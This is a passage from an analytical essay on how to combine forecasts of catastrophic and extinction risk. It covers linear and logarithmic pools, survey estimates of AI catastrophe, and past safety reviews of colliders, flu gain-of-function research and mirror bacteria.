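P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the two forecasts and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. A *logarithmic pool* is the weighted geometric mean of the odds, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

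P / (1 − P) = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)]^w₁ × [p₂ / (1 − p₂)]^w₂

The second formula gets its name because it is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the odds. For tiny probabilities, the odds and the probability are almost equal, so the pooled forecast is close to the geometric mean of the probabilities.

The two methods usually give similar answers for forecasts between 10% and 90%, but not for extinction. With Clancy's weights of 3 to 1 and no halvings, they pool the two annual extinction risks as follows.

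| Method | Pooled annual extinction risk | Break-even worth of the future (world-years) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.0058% | just under 500 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.00055% | about 5,000 |

A funder who values the future at 1,750 world-years should refuse under the first method and approve under the second, even though the world and the forecasters are the same in both rows.

The methods differ most in how they treat a very low forecast. If the superforecasters had put the risk a hundred times lower, the linear pool would hardly change, because the experts' forecast, with a weight of one quarter, already supplies nearly all of it. The logarithmic pool would fall by a factor of 32, and its break-even would rise to about 160,000 world-years.

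People who favour the logarithmic pool see this sensitivity as a virtue. Someone who gives a probability of one in a million rather than one in ten thousand may know something important, and a linear pool loses that information as soon as anyone less informed gives a higher figure. People who favour the linear pool find the sensitivity alarming. If there is a one-in-four chance that the experts are right, the danger they describe does not go away because the other group becomes even more confident. In the extreme case, a single forecast of zero makes the logarithmic pool zero, regardless of the other forecasts or the stakes.

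### The case for the logarithmic pool

There is good evidence that the logarithmic pool makes more accurate forecasts. A 2014 study led by the statistician Ville Satopää compared methods on 69 geopolitical questions that 1,300 people answered. The geometric mean of the odds was more accurate than both the arithmetic mean of the probabilities and the median. It was more accurate still when the researchers moved the result towards 0 or 1 to correct for forecasters who were too cautious. On about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the geometric mean of the odds had a Brier score of 0.116, and the arithmetic mean had a score of 0.122. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better.

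These tests show little about risks as small as extinction. The Metaculus comparison used no probabilities below 1%, and the Brier score would barely differ between such small forecasts anyway. If an event doesn't happen, a 1% forecast scores 0.0001 and a 0.01% forecast scores almost zero. A method could therefore be wrong about tiny risks by a factor of a hundred and still score best. An error that large would matter to the funder, who multiplies the probability by a loss of thousands of world-years.

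The theoretical argument is that a group's forecast should not depend on whether its members update on new evidence before or after pooling. Statisticians call a pool that meets this condition *externally Bayesian*. Suppose one forecaster gives a claim 50% and another gives it 1%. Both then see evidence that is nine times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so each multiplies their odds by nine. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool gives 47% in either order. The linear pool gives 49% if they update first and 75% if they pool first.

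But the linear pool fails only because the weights stayed the same. The first forecaster gave this evidence a probability of 50%, and the second gave it about 11%. Seeing it is therefore a reason to trust the first forecaster more, and the weights should move from 50:50 to about 82:18. Averaging the updated forecasts with those weights also gives 75%, which removes the inconsistency. So if the weights express a belief about which forecaster is right, the linear pool is consistent with probability theory.

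The logarithmic pool is also inconsistent, because its answer can depend on how the analyst groups the outcomes. Suppose two forecasters both give extinction a 10% chance. One gives 80% to a smaller catastrophe and 10% to no catastrophe, and the other reverses those two figures. If the analyst pools only two outcomes, extinction and everything else, the pooled chance of extinction is 10%. If the analyst pools all three outcomes and rescales them to add up to 100%, it is 15%, although both forecasters said 10%. The linear pool gives 10% in both cases.

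### Which average a decision needs

The right way to combine forecasts depends on why they differ. If several people have each looked at part of the evidence and given an overall judgement, every forecast is a clue to the same answer, and it is reasonable to use a method with a good record of combining such clues. But if the forecasts come from rival accounts of the world, only one of which can be true, the overall probability has to be their arithmetic mean, because that is the rule for adding up scenarios.

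Clancy's weights are of the second kind, since they express a three-in-four chance that the superforecasters are correct and the experts are not. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, discusses a simple version of this problem, in which one expert says 10%, another says 1%, and you have no idea which to trust. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%. The essay recommends the arithmetic mean, which is right for someone who really is choosing between the two experts.

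Clancy's tree of halvings has four branches, and in two of them a year of science adds no extinction risk. A logarithmic pool across the branches would therefore be zero, and the last branch could not affect the decision even if its probability were 90%.

Even with the arithmetic mean, it is a mistake to average the break-even thresholds, because the decision depends on the average gain and the average loss. Clancy's two thresholds are 18,967 and 95 world-years, and their weighted average is about 14,000, but the correct figure without the halvings is just under 500.

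Even averaging the risks would be a mistake if the question were how long civilisation would survive on average in a time of perils that lasted forever. The experts' risk implies about 4,400 years and the superforecasters' implies 625,000, so with weights of 1 to 3 the expected survival time is about 470,000 years. Averaging the risks first gives only 17,000 years and using their geometric mean gives about 180,000, both of which are wrong.

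The safe procedure is to work out the consequences under each forecast separately, then average the results. In Clancy's model the extinction penalty is almost exactly proportional to the annual risk, so this gives the same answer as a linear pool to within about 1%. A logarithmic pool gives a figure about ten times too low for this purpose.

Both groups may be wrong, because the true risk could easily lie between 0.00016% and 0.02286%. A better tree would include branches for intermediate risks, each with its own probability. Adding them would change the average, but it would not be a reason to switch to the geometric mean.

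### How an AI forecast fell from 19% to 1.6%

The dispute over the two means had a practical test in 2022, when the Future Fund, a philanthropic foundation, offered prizes for essays that changed its views on AI. The fund put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 15% and said that a figure as low as 3% would be a major change. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, one of the entries, estimated the chance at 1.6%.

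Forty-two people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts to some degree, estimated the probabilities of six steps that would all have to happen for an out-of-control AI to cause an existential catastrophe. The steps came from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. The average estimates ranged from 57%, for an AI's power growing until it permanently disempowers humanity, to 97%, for strong incentives to build such systems. Multiplying the six averages gives an 18.7% chance of such a catastrophe.

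The essay then treated the disagreement between respondents as uncertainty about each step. For each of the six questions, a computer picked a random respondent's answer, and it then multiplied the six answers together. After 5,000 repetitions, more than half of the products were below 3%, while about one in 20 were 50% or higher. The essay summarised the products by the geometric mean of their odds, which gave the 1.6%. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same sampling method in 2018 to argue that an apparently empty universe is not very surprising.

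Shuffling answers between respondents and taking the geometric mean both lower the estimate. Suppose half of the respondents give every step a probability of 20% and the other half give every step 90%. The first group's chance of catastrophe is 0.006%, the second group's is 53%, and the average is 27%. Shuffling answers between the groups creates many mixed chains in which one or two low answers make the product much smaller, so the average falls to 2.8%. Taking the geometric mean of the shuffled products lowers the result further, to 0.6%.

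Shuffling is justified only if the steps are independent, so that a person who is wrong about one step is no more likely to be wrong about the next. That is doubtful, because optimists and pessimists usually disagree about the whole picture. Shuffling mattered less in the actual survey than in the example. It reduced the arithmetic mean of the respondents' own products from 17.3% to about 9.6%. Switching to the geometric mean then lowered the result to 1.6%, so most of the fall came from the choice of average.

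Ross Rheingans-Yoo, who worked at the foundation behind the contest but wrote in a personal capacity, objected to that choice. He argued that if we might live in any of these worlds, each with its own level of risk, the fair betting odds come from the arithmetic mean of those risks. That mean is 9.65%, close enough to the fund's starting point to be of little interest for the prize.

Rheingans-Yoo illustrated this with a coin that decides which of two biased coins to flip next, one landing heads 99% of the time and the other 1%. The chance of heads is 50%, but the geometric mean of the two probabilities is 9.9%. The example doesn't quite apply to the essay, which used odds, because the geometric mean of the odds also gives 50% here.

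The objection works if the example uses an uneven pair of coins. If the second flip is equally likely to use a fair coin or one that lands heads one time in a hundred, heads will come up 25.5% of the time, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 9.1%. Someone who used that figure to price a bet paying $1 on heads would charge 9.1 cents and lose about 16 cents per bet on average. A funder who used the geometric mean to decide about extinction would underestimate the risk in the same way.

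*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* expresses only a weak preference for the geometric mean and puts more emphasis on the distribution. It says that "means are misleading" and that the risk in our world is more likely than not below 3%. Both can be true while the expected risk is near 10%. Like Clancy's conclusion that faster science is more than 90% likely to be good, the 3% claim gives the probability of being in a good world but leaves out how bad the others are. The distribution is still useful, because finding out which kind of world we live in is more valuable when some possible worlds are very safe and others are very dangerous.

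### Medians, means and wild errors

Pooling the two groups first requires combining the individual forecasts within each one. Clancy uses each group's median, another choice that reduces the influence of high estimates. If one of the seven biosecurity experts who answered the final extinction question had said 20%, the group's mean would have been at least 2.9%, while its median would have stayed at 1%.

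The superforecasters' figure is even more sensitive. Clancy found that about one superforecaster in ten put the chance of an engineered pandemic killing over 1% of humanity by 2100 at or above the experts' median of 10.25%. If the same proportion had agreed with the experts' 1% for extinction, the superforecasters' mean would have been at least 0.1%, ten times their median. Putting 0.1% into Clancy's tree lowers the break-even from 1,800 to about 1,100 world-years. Forecasters disagree within groups as well as between them, which the group medians don't show.

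The argument for linear pooling implies that a funder who thinks any one of the forecasters might be right should use the mean. But a high answer may also come from carelessness. Someone who types 10 when they mean 0.1, or who picks 1% because it feels like the smallest sensible answer, will change the mean a lot while barely affecting the median. With seven people whose answers might range from one in a million to one in two, the mean is often little more than the highest answer divided by seven.

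Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies expert judgement, gives a more general warning about averages in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (2026). In a large collection of expert forecasts whose correct answers later became known, the errors were very *fat-tailed*, meaning that enormous misses were far more common than a bell curve would predict. Cooke then simulated averaging more and more numbers from such a distribution. The average may never settle, because another extreme value can move it just as it seems to converge. With single-number forecasts like these, adding more experts or making the panel more diverse made the results worse.

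Probabilities can still be averaged. A probability can't exceed 1, so each forecaster's error is limited and the average will stabilize if enough people take part, though seven is far too few. Cooke's warning applies fully to quantities with no upper limit, such as the value of the future. If a funder asked philosophers how many world-years lie ahead and averaged their answers, the highest answers would largely determine the result.

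Researchers disagree about how fat the tails of the error distribution are. In *Fat Tails in Human Judgment*, Lobo and Yao (2025) examined 73 data sets with more than 169,000 estimates and forecasts. They also found more large errors than a bell curve would produce, but their fitted curves have tails thin enough for averages to converge. They suggest using the number halfway between the mean and the median. The disagreement may come partly from how errors are measured. In an earlier conference paper, *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) measured errors as percentages of the true value, which become huge when the true value is small. The same paper found that agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel performed, so a funder should not give a group more weight just because its members agree.

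Cooke's remedy is to ask experts for whole probability distributions and combine them. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2021) supports this with data from 530 experts who answered 580 questions from their own fields. It found that the median of the experts' combined distribution was a better prediction than a combination of their separate medians. For engineered pandemics, each forecaster would estimate how likely every possible death toll is, and these estimates would replace the average tolls that Clancy had to assume.

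According to Cooke, weighting experts by their measured performance improves the results further. Nobody can measure how well anyone forecasts extinction, but the tournament's resolved questions are a possible substitute. The superforecasters and the experts scored almost equally well on those, so weights based on that record would be close to 50:50 instead of Clancy's 75:25. With the rest of the tree unchanged, the break-even worth of the future would fall to about 870 world-years.

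## Past decisions about research that might have caused a global catastrophe

Scientists and governments have several times decided whether to go ahead with research that someone thought might kill a large part or all of humanity. None of them combined scenarios the way Clancy does. Usually a few specialists estimated the risk, or argued that there was none, and the people running the project decided whether to proceed on that basis.

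The first case was the atomic bomb. In the 1940s, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether a nuclear explosion could start a chain reaction that would burn up the atmosphere or the oceans. An analysis by Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and a colleague found no reason to expect one. It also noted a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and recommended further work. It gave no figure for the risk, and the tests went ahead.

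In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, a leader of the atomic bomb project. In her account, Compton would have stopped the tests if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower. The physicist Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), found nothing in the Los Alamos analysis that could have produced such a number. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made it up and that it was far too large. But Compton never corrected the interview, so Kent infers that three in a million was around the risk Compton would have accepted to get the bomb. With about 2.3 billion people alive at the time, that risk amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations.

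### The safety reports for RHIC

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. A reader of *Scientific American* asked whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not, but mentioned another speculative possibility, a *strangelet*, which is a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks that might turn any ordinary matter it touched into more of itself. Wilczek thought a disaster implausible, but the press covered the story, and Brookhaven's director asked Wilczek and three other physicists for a safety report.

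The panel's main argument was theoretical. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, lists four conditions that would all have to be met for a disaster to happen. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, they would have to be negatively charged so that they attracted nuclei, and the collider would have to be able to make them. The panel considered each condition unlikely and saw no reason to delay the collider.

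The panel also pointed out that cosmic rays have hit the Moon for billions of years at energies like RHIC's without destroying it, which limits how likely any one collision is to start a disaster. The panel made a similar argument about *vacuum decay*, in which a violent enough collision would tip empty space into a lower-energy state that spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have already happened in the part of the universe that could have affected us, and RHIC would add 2 × 10¹¹. The panel therefore put the chance of vacuum decay below 2 in 10³⁶.

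The limits for strangelets were much weaker. Gold is rare in cosmic rays, so the panel had to assume that collisions between iron nuclei were a good enough substitute. On its most cautious assumptions, the Moon's survival showed only that the risk over RHIC's planned ten years was below about 1 in 10,000. The first version of the report called this a comfortable margin. After Kent objected, the panel refined the limit to 1 in 100,000, deleted the word "comfortable" and declined to say what risk would be acceptable.

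In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), three physicists at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, identified a gap in the lunar argument. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would be moving so fast that it would probably break up, while one made in a head-on collision at RHIC might be almost at rest. They therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up inside new stars and destroy them in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years, so the chance of a dangerous strangelet must be below 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. At RHIC's 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, the annual risk is below 1 in 500 million.

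Dar and colleagues concluded that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Kent pointed out that this does not follow. At the highest risk their limit allows, the chance of destroying the Earth within 500 million years would be about 63%. Jaffe and colleagues noted that if strangelets decayed after more than a ten-millionth of a second but before they could reach a star, there would be no sign of them in the supernova record, yet a strangelet made at RHIC might still live long enough to do harm. Both groups thought RHIC was safe, but each had found a scenario that the other's evidence did not rule out.

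RHIC started up in 2000. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, describes the decision and the objections to it. The Department of Energy, which owns Brookhaven, regulates its own research. One of the panel's physicists called the safety question "absurd" and said the director had to take it seriously to protect the laboratory's reputation. The judge Richard Posner noted that all four panel members either planned to take part in RHIC's experiments or wanted their results. Opponents sued in 1999 and 2000, but no court examined whether the risk was acceptable. The laboratory later ran the collider well beyond the planned ten years, at a much higher collision rate and with nuclei that the original report had not considered, including uranium.

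### What a small limit means in deaths

Kent asked how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment should go ahead, a question he thought nobody had seriously examined. He multiplied the published limits on the probability of catastrophe by the 6 billion people then alive.

| Evidence for the limit | Highest risk it allows over ten years | Expected deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of the Moon, most favourable assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
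| Supernova rate, main limit | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Supernova rate, if the Earth's destruction is slow | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Survival of the Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

These are upper limits, and the real risk may well be zero. Kent argued that a limit is reassuring by itself only if people would accept a risk that high. He doubted that any government would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Regulators assess many other hazards by multiplying the probability by the number of people at risk, although De Rújula, who led the CERN group, called it absurd to do this with the world's population. British guidelines for nuclear waste aimed to keep the yearly risk to a group of perhaps five people below one in a million. Kent calculated that the same standard, applied to everyone on Earth, would require a yearly risk far below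 10⁻¹⁵. Counting future generations over the next billion years would lower the limit to 10⁻²².

Some people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven considered a looser test, under which a new extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, which is about one in a billion per year. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not justify those deaths by pointing out that many more people die of natural causes.

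A better objection to Kent's standard is that it leaves out the benefits of the research. Kent partly agrees, since basic physics could lead to discoveries that save many lives, but says the laboratories should then have argued that the risk was worth taking, not that it was negligible. Clancy's figures allow a rough version of that argument. If a collider costs $100 million a year and its research is as valuable per dollar as average science, each year of it is worth about four extra minutes of life for everyone alive. If the future is worth 1,000 world-years, the risk at the main supernova limit is equivalent to everyone losing about one minute, which is less than the benefit. At the most cautious lunar limit, the expected loss is nearly nine hours each, which is far more than the benefit. The decision therefore depended on which physical assumptions one trusted, but the laboratories never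 presented it that way.

Kent's threshold of 10⁻¹⁵ can't be applied to science as a whole. Even the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk, 0.00016% a year, is more than a billion times as high. A funder who applied the threshold that broadly would have to oppose all science, however much it improved health and income. A strict limit makes sense for a collider because the world loses little if the collider stays switched off.

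### Survival as evidence, and the Large Hadron Collider

The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody is left to observe a catastrophe that kills everyone. Even if most planets were destroyed early, people would still find themselves on one that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom tried to correct for this in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), using the date the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If cosmic catastrophes were frequent, they argued, most civilisations would have arisen on planets that formed much earlier. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes hit any given place less than about once in a billion years. The RHIC report implied that natural collisions would cause these disasters at least 1,000 times as often as a collider would, so they put the risk from colliders below 10⁻¹² a year.

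Kent's *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* says their argument rests on a fundamental error. If catastrophes destroy planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving its first few billion years is the same whenever it formed, so the Earth's late formation is not evidence about the rate. The argument works only for a disaster that would also have stopped the planet from forming. Vacuum decay seems to be such a disaster, but strangelets and black holes are not. For those, Tegmark and Bostrom could still point to the other planets and to very old stars, whose survival observer bias doesn't explain. Kent also noted that on cautious assumptions the factor of 1,000 falls to 10, which would raise the limit to 10⁻¹⁰ a year.

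By then CERN was building the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which would reach much higher energies. A panel that CERN described as independent had declared it safe in 2003. A second group updated the safety assessment in 2008. Johnson (2009) complains in *The Black Hole Case* that all five of its members were CERN theorists. The 2008 report's title page lists four members from CERN and one from Moscow, so the group was still hardly independent.

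Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that cosmic rays hitting the Earth have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. But black holes made by cosmic rays would be moving fast, while the collider's might be slow, so the report gave three further reasons to think that black holes posed no danger. First, microscopic black holes should evaporate almost at once. Second, if they did not evaporate, they should keep an electric charge. The Earth and the Sun would then have stopped billions of those made by cosmic rays, with no visible effect. Third, if they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The report found no basis for any conceivable threat, and CERN switched the machine on that September.

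The report included no probability of disaster. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), no physicist has published a probability of disaster from black holes at the LHC, though Michelangelo Mangano, a member of the safety group, gave a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford.

The LHC safety analysis also does not automatically apply to more powerful colliders. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, had to redo it for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy, because the evidence from stars changes considerably at higher energies.

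### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

A figure like 10⁻⁴⁰ holds only if the argument behind it is sound, and Ord and colleagues give a formula for the risk when it may not be. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the safety argument is sound. The argument is either sound or flawed, so the total probability is the sum of the two cases:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

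A safety report estimates only P(X | A). The second term in the formula is the risk that comes from a possible flaw in the argument. The formula is again a linear pool, weighted by the probability that the argument is sound.

The RHIC case shows how easily the second term can take over. The supernova argument takes about 30 steps. If each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument has about a 0.3% chance of being flawed. Its limit on the ten-year risk was 1 in 50 million. The possible flaw adds more than that if the chance of disaster, given a flawed argument, is above

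(1/50,000,000) ÷ 0.003 ≈ 1/150,000

To estimate how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues divide A into three parts: the theory is adequate (*T*), the model built from it is adequate (*M*), and the calculations are correct (*C*). Then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

Each part has failed in well-known cases. Theory failed when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew about radioactivity. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. As evidence of errors in general, the paper uses the retraction rate in medical journals, which would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones.

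NASA made the clearest miscalculation. In 1999 its Cassini probe, carrying 72 pounds of plutonium, was due to pass within 500 miles of the Earth. According to Johnson, NASA put the chance of an accidental re-entry below one in a million, and the chance that a software error would cause one at 3 in a trillion. Cassini passed safely, but a few weeks later NASA lost another spacecraft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, because some of its software used English units instead of metric ones. We can't calculate a failure rate from one loss, but this one makes 3 in a trillion very hard to believe.

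Even a survey about improbable disasters can contain a slip. Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, asked 20 physicists whether unlimited technology could trigger vacuum decay, supposing that our vacuum is unstable. They report an average answer of 18.8%. But they also say that five people answered 90% or more, one said 50% and one said 10%, which makes the average at least 25.5%. (They stress that the survey has no bearing on existing or planned colliders.)

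For the LHC, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, which is equivalent to a 1.5-in-10-million chance of killing all 6.5 billion people. If the safety argument had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument, and concluded that the 2008 report should not be the final assessment of the LHC's safety.

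This last probability is the weak point in their case, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Jaffe and colleagues made this point about RHIC, arguing that the loopholes in the cosmic-ray evidence do not make dangerous strangelets any more likely. Their four conditions are the kind of further argument that Ord and colleagues ask for. If each condition had an independent 1-in-20 chance of being true, the chance that all four held would be 1 in 160,000, just under the threshold above. But one basic mistake about strange matter could make several of them true together, which would raise the risk.

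The formula doesn't rule out every action. Dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, but so might not dropping it, and since we know of no mechanism for either, the two chances cancel. The formula also implies that an argument can be made safer by adding others that would fail for different reasons, as the LHC group did with its three lines of defence. The conclusion doesn't depend on complete trust in Ord and colleagues. Someone who thought their method 90% likely to be wrong would still have to raise the reported one-in-a-billion risk in their example to about one in 10 million, instead of the one in a million their method gives.

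### Making viruses more transmissible

Influenza pandemics and laboratory accidents do happen, whereas the collider disputes concerned objects that may not exist. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States announced that they had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between mammals. They wanted to learn how easily the virus might gain this ability naturally. About half of the people with recorded H5N1 infections had died, although *Dangerous Science* (Rozell, 2020) gives a range of 1% to 60% for the virus's true lethality.

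The first dispute was about publication. An American advisory board recommended in November 2011 that the journals leave out the methods. A World Health Organization panel recommended full publication the following February, and in March the board reversed itself. The board could not enforce either of its recommendations. When it reviewed an earlier paper, on the 1918 influenza virus, the editor of *Science* said he would have published the paper even if the board had voted against it (Evans, Selgelid and Simpson, 2022, *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*).

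The second dispute was about accidents. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby used past laboratory infections to estimate that a year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1-in-10,000 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Based on the possible lethality of ordinary H5N1, such a pandemic could kill between 20 million and 1.6 billion people. Multiplying the two ranges gives between 2,000 and well over a million expected deaths per laboratory-year. The result varies so much mostly because it is uncertain how deadly the virus would be. The modified strains turned out to be less lethal in ferrets than the natural one.

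Fouchier replied that records from other laboratories did not apply to his, which had extra precautions, and calculated that an infection would escape from it less than once in 33 billion years. The formula for flawed arguments suggests that this estimate deserves little weight. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that his calculation is wrong and that, if it is wrong, the risk is at the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. The yearly chance of a pandemic is then at least 1 in 10 million, about 3,300 times Fouchier's figure. If a pandemic would kill 20 million people, one laboratory would cause at least two expected deaths a year.

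The US government paused funding for this kind of work on influenza, SARS and MERS in October 2014 and commissioned a formal assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The assessment, more than 1,000 pages long, mostly compared the modified viruses with natural strains. It gave no overall probability of a pandemic because data on laboratory accidents were poor. Rozell notes that it failed to settle the controversy. He argues that nobody has a reliable and generally accepted way to value the benefits of research, and that such assessments are more useful for finding safer ways to answer the same scientific question than for deciding policy. The advisory board concluded in 2016 that some of these studies should not be done because their risks outweighed their benefits.

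The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and required a special review of proposals likely to create a potential pandemic virus. In 2024 it announced a broader policy to take effect the next year. An executive order of May 2025 told officials to replace that policy, ended federal funding for such dangerous research in countries such as China, and suspended it elsewhere until new rules were ready. Neither Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate nor Fouchier's had changed much in the meantime, so the rules changed more because of politics than because of new evidence about risk.

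Evans and colleagues support government limits on publishing the most dangerous findings, but warn that a crude weighing of harms and benefits can become an excuse for censorship. They want independent oversight of whoever does the weighing. This concern would be much greater if officials tried to restrain science in general. The 2014 pause covered a few kinds of experiment on three groups of viruses, while vaccine research and most of virology continued. The pause was possible largely because it disrupted so little research, and for the same reason it provides little evidence about whether slowing science overall would do more good than harm.

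### Mirror bacteria

The most recent case, mirror bacteria, is unusual because scientists gave the warning long before anyone could make them. Many of the molecules of life exist in only one of two mirror-image forms. A bacterium built entirely from the opposite forms might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and few natural predators could control it. In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists, including some who had been working towards mirror cells, argued in *Science* that nobody should create such bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe. They thought the technology was at least a decade away.

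They gave no probability of disaster and placed the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to proceed. That is easier to justify here than for RHIC or for science as a whole, because they saw few benefits that depended on a complete mirror organism. Chemists can make individual mirror molecules for medicines without one. With so little expected gain, even a very uncertain risk is enough to decide against the project, and no one has to choose between the forecasts of experts and superforecasters.

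Scientists agree less about the research that leads up to a mirror cell. At meetings in 2025, they disagreed about how far short of one they should stop, because some of the intermediate steps would also help to make drugs. Banning the final organism sacrifices almost nothing, but extending the ban to each earlier step sacrifices more useful science for a less certain reduction in risk.

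## Whether a small chance of a vast loss should decide the matter

People can oppose mirror bacteria without saying what the future is worth, but whether to speed up science as a whole depends on that value. Using Clancy's probabilities, the benefits of faster science equal the expected loss from extinction if the future is worth about 1,800 world-years. Any estimate of the future's worth is an average over scenarios, and a few unlikely scenarios can account for most of that average.

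### An average that depends on its extremes

Clancy gives the example of humanity settling the galaxy. The population might then grow a billionfold and last for billions of years, which comes to at least 10¹⁸ world-years. Someone who gives this a one-in-a-trillion chance should add a million world-years to the expected value of the future. That is over 50 times the break-even value calculated from the superforecasters' figures, so faster science would fail the test whichever forecasters were right.

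No evidence could distinguish a chance of one in 500 trillion from one in 600 trillion, yet the difference can decide whether to refuse the grants. At one in 500 trillion, the galaxy adds 2,000 world-years to the expected loss, which is enough by itself to refuse them. At one in 600 trillion, it adds about 1,700, which is not quite enough.

More ordinary disagreements have a similar effect. In 1998 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman considered someone who does not know which discount rate is right. Weitzman argued that this person should average the weights that the rates give to each future year, instead of averaging the rates. If pᵢ is the credence in rate rᵢ, the average weight for year *t* matches that of a single rate

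R(t) = −(1/t) × ln Σ pᵢ e^(−rᵢt)

As *t* grows, the terms with high rates shrink to almost nothing, and R(t) falls towards the lowest rate that has any credence. With equal credence in 0.2% and 1.1%, R(t) starts at 0.65% and falls to 0.27% for welfare 1,000 years away.

The table applies this to a funder with three candidate rates, using Clancy's assumption that income grows by 1% a year.

| Yearly discount rate | Credence | Worth of the future (world-years) | Credence × worth |
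|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 50% | 130 | 66 |
| 0.2% | 40% | 1,750 | 700 |
| 0.05% | 10% | 22,000 | 2,200 |
| All | 100% | | almost 3,000 |

The lowest rate has a tenth of the credence but supplies three-quarters of the total. Averaging the rates first would give 0.635% and a future worth only 280 world-years, which would reverse the conclusion about science. Weitzman averages the weights instead. This is clearly right when the rate is a yearly chance of extinction, because the average weight is then the probability that anyone is still alive in that year. It is more debatable when the rates express rival moral views about how much future people matter.

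### Lasting danger and bad futures

David Thorstad has argued that the more likely people think extinction is, the less they should expect to gain from preventing it. Suppose every year carries the same risk *r* of extinction and every year survived is worth one world-year. Civilisation then lasts 1/*r* years on average. Removing an amount δ of this year's risk saves δ/*r* world-years, so removing all of it saves *r*/*r* = 1 world-year. This is true however high or low the risk is, because the same risk returns the next year.

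Toby Ord has put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. If that risk never changed, the future would last about 550 years on average. That is well below the threshold of 1,800 world-years, so the grants would pass. With Clancy's 1% income growth, though, the same future is worth about 2,050 world-years, and the grants would narrowly fail.

The usual reply is that the danger will not last. If humanity survives the next century or two, it may develop defences or spread to other planets, and the yearly risk may fall to something like one in a million. Even a 1% credence in that outcome adds nearly 10,000 world-years, far more than Thorstad's argument subtracted. Thorstad answers that the risk would have to fall enormously, soon and permanently, and that nobody has given good reasons to expect this.

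Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* considers the fallback position that a 1% credence is modest enough to need no defence. It objects that a strong and initially implausible claim needs extensive argument before anyone should give it even that probability. Otherwise anyone can play what the blog calls the naming game and keep naming high-stakes, low-probability claims, as critics of Pascal's wager did when they listed other gods.

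The galaxy example is open to this objection. A year of science adds an extinction risk of about 1 in 65,000, averaged over Clancy's scenarios. If the same year also raised a surviving humanity's chance of settling the galaxy by one part in 65,000, the two effects would cancel. Clancy's model includes only the extinction risk. A funder who counts the value of settling the galaxy has no good reason to leave out the chance that science makes settlement more likely.

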